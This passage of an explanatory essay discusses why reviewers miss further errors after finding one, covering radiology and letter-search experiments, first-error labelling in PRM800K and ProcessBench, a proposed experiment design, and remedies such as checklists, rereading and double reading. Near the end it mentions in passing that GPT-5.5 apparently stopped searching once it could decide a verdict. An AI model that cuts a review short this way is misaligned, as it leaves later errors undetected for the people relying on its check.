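If a single serious error means rejection, she rejects the same 875 reports in all three cases. Once she has found one, the remaining pages can't change the verdict, so she may as well move on to another report.

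The last column matters if a reviewer corrects the errors she found and then releases the report. Reviewers who stop at the first error they find leave 625 more errors in the released reports than reviewers who read on and detect later errors equally well. Those who read on but detect later errors less well, which is the subsequent search miss effect, leave 125 more. An organisation worried about the effect should therefore first check whether its reviewers finish the documents.

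Finding further errors can still matter when a report is rejected. If an AI system edits the rejected report using the reviewer's comments, every error she didn't mention is likely to survive into the next version, but a full list of errors is of little use if the system writes a new report from scratch. The argument for stopping after one error also doesn't apply to the obvious but trivial errors that cause most concern, because an error like a wrong date on page 2 is seldom a reason to reject a report.

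Between these cases, a reviewer can weigh the time it takes to read on against the harm a missed error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this reasoning in a test of an AI model that checked company accounts. According to the prompt, looking up one line took 3 minutes and an undetected error would waste 10 hours (600 minutes). Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worth doing when the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two when the chance of an error was near 4.5%.

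The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but a reviewer can do the same calculation. Suppose that the rest of a report takes 30 minutes to read, that the reviewer notices half of all serious errors, and that each missed one adds 10 hours of work later. Reading on then saves time on average if the chance of another serious error is above 30/(0.5 × 600) in minutes, or 10%. If errors tend to cluster, finding one is a reason to stop only if it already determines what will happen to the document.

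### When the review becomes a training label

Companies also use people's judgements of AI-written text to train the next model, so a missed error can do harm even if nobody reads the report again. Suppose that 1,000 reports each contain a wrong date and a reversed conclusion, and that reviewers mark 900 of the dates and 400 of the conclusions. If the company treats every unmarked passage as correct, 600 reversed conclusions go into the training data as examples of good work. Training would then discourage wrong dates more consistently than reversed conclusions, even though reversed conclusions do more harm. If the reviewers would have caught 500 of the conclusions had the dates been correct, the wrong dates caused 100 of the 600 bad labels.

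The harm depends on how detailed the labels are. If the company records only whether each report contains an error, a reviewer who finds the date error labels the report correctly even if they miss the error in the conclusion. With the same detection rates, and assuming that finding one error is independent of finding the other, about 940 of the 1,000 labels would be correct. Missing the error in the conclusion does the most damage when labels apply to individual passages and unmarked passages count as approved.

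### Labels that stop at the first error by rule

In some labelling schemes, people stop at the first error and leave the rest unlabelled. The best-known example is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues. It contains about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers went through each solution in order and stopped at the first incorrect step.

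Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first mistake, partly to limit the cost of labelling and partly to make a fair comparison with a cheaper method that checks only the final answer. For a wrong solution, both methods reveal that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labelling later mistakes would have given the step-by-step method a further advantage.

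ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) uses the same rule to test models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in AI-written solutions, and the model being tested has to identify that step or report that there is no error. The rule suits mathematics because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the third step of a solution gives x as 5 when it is 4, and the fourth gives 2x as 10, the fourth step follows correctly from a false premise. Labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

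More recent practice is mixed. In 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team still removed all steps after the first error when training a model to judge mathematical solutions. In the study by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists logged every error in each report, along with its type, significance and the line where it occurred.

The rule would waste a lot of information in a long report. If a labeller stopped at a wrong date on page 2, the remaining 28 pages would have no labels, even though most of their content doesn't depend on that date. The later errors shouldn't count as subsequent search misses, because the labeller would have chosen to stop rather than overlooked them. If the data record where the labeller stopped, users can see which pages are unlabelled. The loss becomes much more serious if someone later treats those pages as error-free.

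### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could answer the question with four versions of the same report, identical except for the date on page 2 and the conclusion on page 19.

| Version | Date on page 2 | Conclusion on page 19 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious error alone** | Correct | Reversed | How often people find the serious error when the obvious one is absent |
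| **Both errors** | Wrong | Reversed | How often they find it when the obvious one is present |
| **Obvious error alone** | Wrong | Correct | How often they object to a correct conclusion when the date is wrong |
| **Neither error** | Correct | Correct | How often they object to a correct conclusion when the date is right |

The main result is the difference between the first two versions. The other two measure false alarms, which help show whether a wrong date makes reviewers worse at spotting a reversed conclusion or only more reluctant to report anything. Including reports with neither error also keeps reviewers from learning to expect an error in every report.

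A computer should randomly assign the versions to reviewers. Nobody should read the same report twice, because a reviewer who had seen one version would know where to look in the next. With four different reports, each reviewer could read one in each version, in random order, and the researchers would rotate the versions so that every report appeared equally often in all four. Otherwise, a difference caused by a few more careful readers in one group could easily be mistaken for an effect of the date.

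The reviewers also need a reason to read to the end. If they believe that one error is enough to reject the report, some will sensibly stop there, and the experiment will measure that decision instead of any loss of attention. The researchers could tell reviewers that an editor will correct whatever they find and then publish the report. The researchers should record how long each page was open, to distinguish reviewers who stopped early from those who read page 19 and missed the error.

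The order of the errors should also vary, with the obvious error after the serious one in some reports. Someone who reads straight through won't have seen the obvious error when she reaches the serious one. If reviewers still miss the serious error more often when the obvious one is present, that would need another explanation, such as reading the report out of order.

The same four versions would work for an AI reviewer. They include the single-error copies that Zubeldia and colleagues decided against because of the cost.

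### Planting the errors

Preparing the versions would be difficult. Fox and colleagues tried to remove single facts completely from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failed attempts, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place.

A long report has the same problem on a larger scale. If the researchers reverse a conclusion on page 19 but leave it correct in the summary and final chapter, they create a contradiction that a reader can notice without checking any figures. To study false conclusions instead of contradictions, they would have to change every passage that repeats the conclusion.

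They would also have to remove errors that they hadn't planted. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from public data sets with transcripts of the consultations, and their AI auditors found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 7 and 11 in the two data sets. If a report already contained eight errors, almost every reader would find one before reaching the serious error on page 19, so the version with only the serious error planted would no longer show whether readers catch it when they haven't found another error first. Several experts should rate the severity of the planted errors before the experiment starts, given how often the radiologists disagreed about severity.

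### How many readings it would take

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of readings for each version. It assumes the usual aims, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive:

Readings per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- p₁ is the share of reviewers who find the serious error when it is alone.
- p₂ is the share who find it when the obvious error is there too.

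If detection falls from 50% to 40%, each version needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 readings. A fall from 50% to 45% would need about 1,560 per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. For the 10-point fall, the two versions with the serious error would need about 770 readings in total, and the two without it would add more.

The formula treats every reading as independent, which is not true when the same people read several reports. If each reviewer read ten reports, all in the same version, and the correlation between results from the same reviewer was 0.05, the number of readings needed per version would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, from 385 to about 560. Giving each reviewer every version avoids most of this increase, because a reviewer's general carefulness then affects all versions alike. The study also needs several reports, because 770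 readings of one report would give a precise answer that might not hold for any other.

Collecting enough readings is feasible. Corbière and colleagues collected 600, which would give 300 for each of two versions, enough to detect a fall of about 11 points. But CT reports are short, and if a 30-page report took an hour to review, the main comparison alone would take about 770 hours of skilled work.

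### From the presence of an error to finding it

Comparing the versions shows the effect of including the obvious error, which some reviewers will overlook. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 readers per version, 500 find the serious error when it appears alone and 420 find it when both errors appear, a fall of 8 percentage points. In the second group, 800 people find the obvious error first.

If the obvious error had no effect on the 200 who missed it, all 80 lost catches came from the 800 who found it, and finding it lowered their catch rate by 80/800, or 10 percentage points. Comparing the 800 directly with the 200 would be misleading because the 800 are probably more careful readers.

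The calculation is valid only if the obvious error affects reviewers solely through their finding it. If its mere presence lowered everyone's chance of finding the serious error by 3 points, that would account for 30 of the 80 lost catches. The other 50 would be spread over the 800 people who found the obvious error, so finding it would lower their chance by only about 6 points. Such an effect of mere presence is a real possibility in a letter display, where both targets are in view at once. It is less likely in a long report, where an unnoticed wrong date on page 2 would have little effect on how someone reads page 19.

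A more likely problem is that some people notice the wrong date but don't bother to flag it. If 950 of the 1,000 had noticed it and only 800 had flagged it, the 80 lost catches would be spread over 950 people, and the effect of noticing it would be about 8.4 points instead of 10. Asking reviewers at the end whether they had seen the wrong date would give a rough check, though some who hadn't would probably say they had.

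## What reduces subsequent misses?

Ending the search at the first find and returning later to look for the rest is the remedy with the best evidence. In letter displays, this eliminated the measured increase in misses for both university participants and airport security officers. Thinking aloud may have helped radiologists avoid subsequent misses in one experiment, but checklists have mostly had disappointing results.

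### Thinking aloud and checklists

All 20 readers in the thinking-aloud study described what they were attending to, so they can be compared only with silent readers in earlier experiments. Berbaum and colleagues found that adding a nodule did not lower the area under the ROC curve for the other abnormalities. But a smaller effect remained when they counted abnormalities that a reader missed on one version of a film but not the other.

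Talking may have helped because each radiologist was in effect working through a private checklist. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tested this in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) by giving 20 radiologists a printed checklist, a booklet with a page for each film on which they had to report on every region of the chest. The nodule again had no measurable effect on accuracy, but overall accuracy was lower than in the thinking-aloud study, with an average area of 0.68 instead of 0.75. The researchers concluded that the results did not justify recommending a checklist.

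The researchers gave two explanations for the poor scores. The order of the regions differed from the order some readers preferred, and all readers had to look away from the image to use the booklet. AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade-press article on the study, reports that 18 of the 20 readers found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who would consider using a checklist were less accurate than the rest (0.64 against 0.71), and the nodule affected them more.

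However, the booklet may not have done any harm. Readers without a checklist scored about the same as those with the booklet in the white-dot experiment, *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007), which also used 57 chest films. If the films were the same and the scores are comparable, the booklet had little effect on accuracy, and talking raised it.

Ten years later, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) replaced the booklet with a spoken checklist so that radiologists could keep their eyes on the image (*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*). The table compares their results with those of Berbaum and colleagues (2015), whose radiologists read digital chest images without a checklist. It includes even the most tentative reports.

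| | Other abnormalities reported, without → with nodule | False alarms, without → with nodule |
|---|---|---|
| **No checklist, 2015** | 46.7% → 39.5% | 17.4% → 11.6% |
| **Spoken checklist, 2016** | 67% → 57% | 24% → 18% |

When radiologists used the checklist, the nodule made them at least as reluctant to report other abnormalities as it did when they didn't. It may also have made them worse at detecting these abnormalities. With the false alarm rate held at 10%, Berbaum and colleagues found a significant drop in detection in one of four analyses (from 49% to 44%, P = .03).

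Still, the radiologists with a checklist reported many more abnormalities: 57% even when a nodule was present, compared with 46.7% for radiologists who had no checklist and saw images without a nodule. The false alarm rates were almost the same. Different people took part in the two experiments, and the images may have differed in difficulty, so the checklist might not explain the difference. But a checklist that raises detection in general can be worth using even if it doesn't reduce subsequent search misses.

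(The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues states that the two checklists "did affect" subsequent search misses. A "not" seems to be missing, since the sentence contrasts them with a task in which a checklist helped.)

### When a checklist did help

That task comes from *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020). Participants memorised three specific pictures and three categories, such as animals or hats, then looked for any of these among 4 to 12 images. The categories stood for the unexpected findings that a radiologist should report while looking for something else. In the first experiment, participants missed 30% of the images that belonged to a category. Occasional reminders, in which a red box surrounded one such image, did not help.

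Next, the researchers asked two questions about each display, first whether it contained any of the particular pictures and then whether it contained anything from the categories. Participants still missed 35% of the category images. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one on the second, so the second search was fairly cursory. They searched most diligently for a category image when they had already found one of the pictures, which the satisfaction account would not predict.

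A checklist that made participants answer yes or no for each of the six targets did help. They then missed about 18% of the category images, but took about 8.5 seconds per display, almost three times as long as with two questions. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because category images appeared in 18% of these displays, compared with 10% before, and people miss common targets less often. Participants also missed more of the memorised pictures when a display contained two of them (4.5% against 1.3%), which could be a subsequent search miss effect that persisted despite the checklist.

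A simpler method may work for targets that are hard to see. *Stepping into the Same River Twice*, a conference abstract on letter search, reports that a cue showing where items were, but not which one was the target, reduced the number of targets that people missed repeatedly. A rough equivalent in a document would be to make the reviewer tick every factual claim as she checks it, whether or not anything looks wrong.

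### Ending the search at the first find

Cain and colleagues ran seven experiments in which clicking on a T ended the search. The display came back later without that T, and kept coming back until the participant indicated that nothing was left to find. A display with two Ts therefore appeared three times if the participant made no mistakes.

In the first experiment, the display returned after a half-second blank screen. In the other six, it returned after three to five other searches. The researchers then tried to make the returning displays easier to recognise, because people who recognised one might stop too early. They put a different photograph behind each display, told some participants about the repetitions, and in one experiment marked the repeated displays with a coloured border.

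| Participants | How the display returned | Found a lone faint T | Found a faint T after the dark one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 from a university** | After half a second | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| **12 from a university** | After 3–5 other searches | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| **12 from a university** | The same, with photographs | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| **12 from a university** | The same, and told of the repetitions | 59.0% | 56.6% |
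| **22 from a university** | The same, with borders | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| **16 airport officers** | With photographs, not told | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| **13 airport officers** | With photographs, told | 64.9% | 65.7% |

The loss disappeared with the longer interval. The 58 university participants found 61.2% of lone faint Ts and 61.4% of those that remained after a first find. The difference could plausibly be about 4 points in either direction, so a small loss is still possible. The officers found slightly more of the remaining Ts than of the lone ones (63.4% against 60.5%), but the difference was not significant.

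### Removing the target and starting afresh

Removing the found T still left a loss of 9 points when the display returned after half a second. The rest of the improvement came when the interval was longer. Cain and colleagues think the searches done in between cleared the found target from working memory.

A simpler possibility is that participants forgot where they had looked. After half a second, they probably still remembered and carried on from where they had stopped, without rechecking letters they had passed over. After several other searches, they would have forgotten, so they searched the whole display again. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who saw the same letter displays twice missed targets mostly at random. A fresh search should therefore find a remaining T about as often as it would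 find a lone T, even if finding the first T never impaired anything.

The 9-point loss is probably also an overestimate, because Cain and colleagues used the usual calculation. If participants found the dark T first in 80% of the displays where they found both, the formula from Becker and colleagues gives an expected rate of 54%, and the real loss would be about 4 points.

None of the seven experiments used a long interval without also removing the found target, so they can't show whether starting afresh works when the target is still there. This matters to reviewers because it is easier to put a report aside for a day than to get every flagged error corrected first.

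Cain and colleagues did not measure the total time added. Their participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a display the second time they saw it. That is close to the 6.6 seconds that Adamo's participants kept looking after a first find when nothing interrupted them. The tasks differed, but when people search for letters, starting again seems to take little more time than continuing.

Airport officers in the United States already do something similar. When they notice a suspicious object in a bag, they remove it and X-ray the bag again. Cain and colleagues think this probably reduces subsequent search misses, but they advise testing the method in each field before changing any policy, because real scenes may be easier to remember than letters.

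### Correcting the error and reading again

The closest equivalent in document review is to flag the wrong date, have it corrected, do something else and then read the clean copy. This procedure and the four after it are inferences from the search experiments, and no experiment has tested any of them on documents.

Rereading relies on the two changes made in the letter displays. The wrong date no longer takes up the reviewer's attention, and she gets a second chance to notice what she missed. The second chance would help her even if finding the date had not caused her to miss the reversed conclusion.

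Rereading takes much longer with a report than with letters, because a 30-page report that takes an hour to read can take up to another hour to reread. If she reads in order, she can reread less, since finding the first error can only have affected what she read afterward. If that error was on page 25, she has about five pages to reread, but if it was on page 2, she has nearly the whole report.

Rereading could fail because the reviewer remembers the text. Cain and colleagues note that their letter displays were very hard to remember, but a reviewer will probably recall the argument and may skim it, as people did with the second question in Nartker and colleagues' experiments. She may also misread the conclusion the same way twice. An AI model can start a second review without any memory of the first, but Claude still tended to miss the same errors.

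### Separate passes for separate kinds of error

A reviewer could read once for dates and figures, once for sources and once for the argument. If the perceptual set account is correct, finding a wrong date makes her look for more wrong dates. That does no harm while she is checking dates, and she has a different task when she reads for the argument. Cain and colleagues point to similar proposals for luggage screening, such as searching first for guns and then for bombs.

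In experiments by Nartker and colleagues, asking about two kinds of target in turn did not help, because people did most of their searching during the first question. A reviewer therefore has to actually search on each pass, which probably means producing something each time, such as a list of the main conclusions with the page that supports each one.

Some passes can be shorter than others. If a full reading takes an hour, she might check the dates and figures in 15 minutes by skipping everything else, and the sources in another 15. Checking the argument still takes the full hour, so the total is an hour and a half. Errors that belong to none of the three categories could escape every pass. She might also notice a doubtful inference while checking dates, leave it for later and forget it, so she should be free to mark anything she sees.

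Separate passes are easy to arrange with AI reviewers, since each pass can be its own request that doesn't include the findings of the others. Models given narrow instructions often leave out everything else, so a general review should accompany the narrow ones.

### A second reader

Wolfe and colleagues suggest that having a second reader, known as double reading, could reduce errors because two people are unlikely to miss all the same ones. Suppose 1,000 reports each contain one serious error and each reader has a 50% chance of finding it.

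| | First reader finds | Second reader adds | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The readers work independently** | 500 | 250 | 750 (75%) |
| **The second sees the first's marks and finds 40% of what the first missed** | 500 | 200 | 700 (70%) |

The marks cause the second reader to miss 50 serious errors, a fifth of the additional ones they could have found. The 40% figure is only an assumption. The experiments with computer marks showed that the number missed depends on how far people trust the marks to cover everything.

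The 75% is optimistic because some errors are hard for everybody. Wolfe and colleagues scored repeated misses on a scale from 0, where a second miss is pure chance, to 1, where the same person always misses the same targets. The average was 0.20 when the target stood apart from other letters and 0.30 when it was in a cluster. If two readers' misses overlapped to the same degree, they would together find between 67.5% and 70% of the serious errors, even without seeing each other's marks. Two people's misses may overlap less than one person's repeated misses do, but serious errors in a report may also be harder to see than the high-contrast letters.

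Even if the first reader's comments are hidden, the wrong date is still on page 2, so the second reader will probably find it too and may then miss the reversed conclusion for the same reason as the first. It would be better to correct the date and give the second reader a copy with no sign of the change. Someone then has to check the correction, since the second reader won't know about it.

Giving a second reader a clean copy mainly takes another hour of skilled work. The clean copy itself adds little work if the errors already found have been corrected. If they haven't, the second reader also spends time repeating the first reader's comments. Even with a perfectly clean copy, the procedure can fail if each reader is less careful because she knows there is another. The second reader would also find fewer additional errors if both had the same blind spots, for example because they were copies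 of one AI model.

### Serious errors first

Looking for the most serious errors first can help even if it doesn't prevent subsequent search misses, because it changes which errors people miss. A reviewer who starts by checking the conclusions against the evidence should find the reversed conclusion before the wrong date can interfere, and overlooking the date afterwards would do less harm.

She might first list the five claims that would do the most harm if false and trace each to the figures behind it, then read the report from beginning to end. This takes extra time because she has to find the relevant passages out of order and then read them again later. She also has to judge in advance where a serious error would be, so the initial check won't cover a false premise that nobody thought to list.

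Someone checking a report for serious errors can't choose not to notice a typo. She could limit the interruption by underlining the typo and writing the comment later, or by having a spelling checker remove such errors before she starts. Finding one serious error could also make her miss another, especially if the first seems enough to decide what happens to the report.

Radiologists have also tried changing the order in which they report abnormalities. Cain and colleagues list an experiment on this among several attempts that, in their view, had not truly eliminated subsequent misses under time pressure. The experiment concerned abdominal examinations with contrast dye, so it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer should check the conclusions first.

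### Asking for all errors

A reviewer who only has to decide whether a report is acceptable may stop once she knows the answer, as GPT-5.5 apparently did with letters. Asking her for every error removes that reason to stop. This should help most if she would otherwise leave the last pages unread, and least if she reads every page but has become less attentive.

The request adds reading time, some of it wasted when the first error is already enough to reject the report. It may also produce more false alarms, because a reviewer who feels she ought to find something may start objecting to correct passages. Stating how many errors to expect would make this worse, as it did for several AI models.

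Such a request probably won't be enough on its own. Radiologists in the chest experiments were free to report every abnormality they suspected, yet a nodule made them more reluctant to do so. An editor could try separately asking the reviewer for passages she doubted but couldn't show to be wrong. This might recover some errors she noticed but left out, but not those she never noticed.
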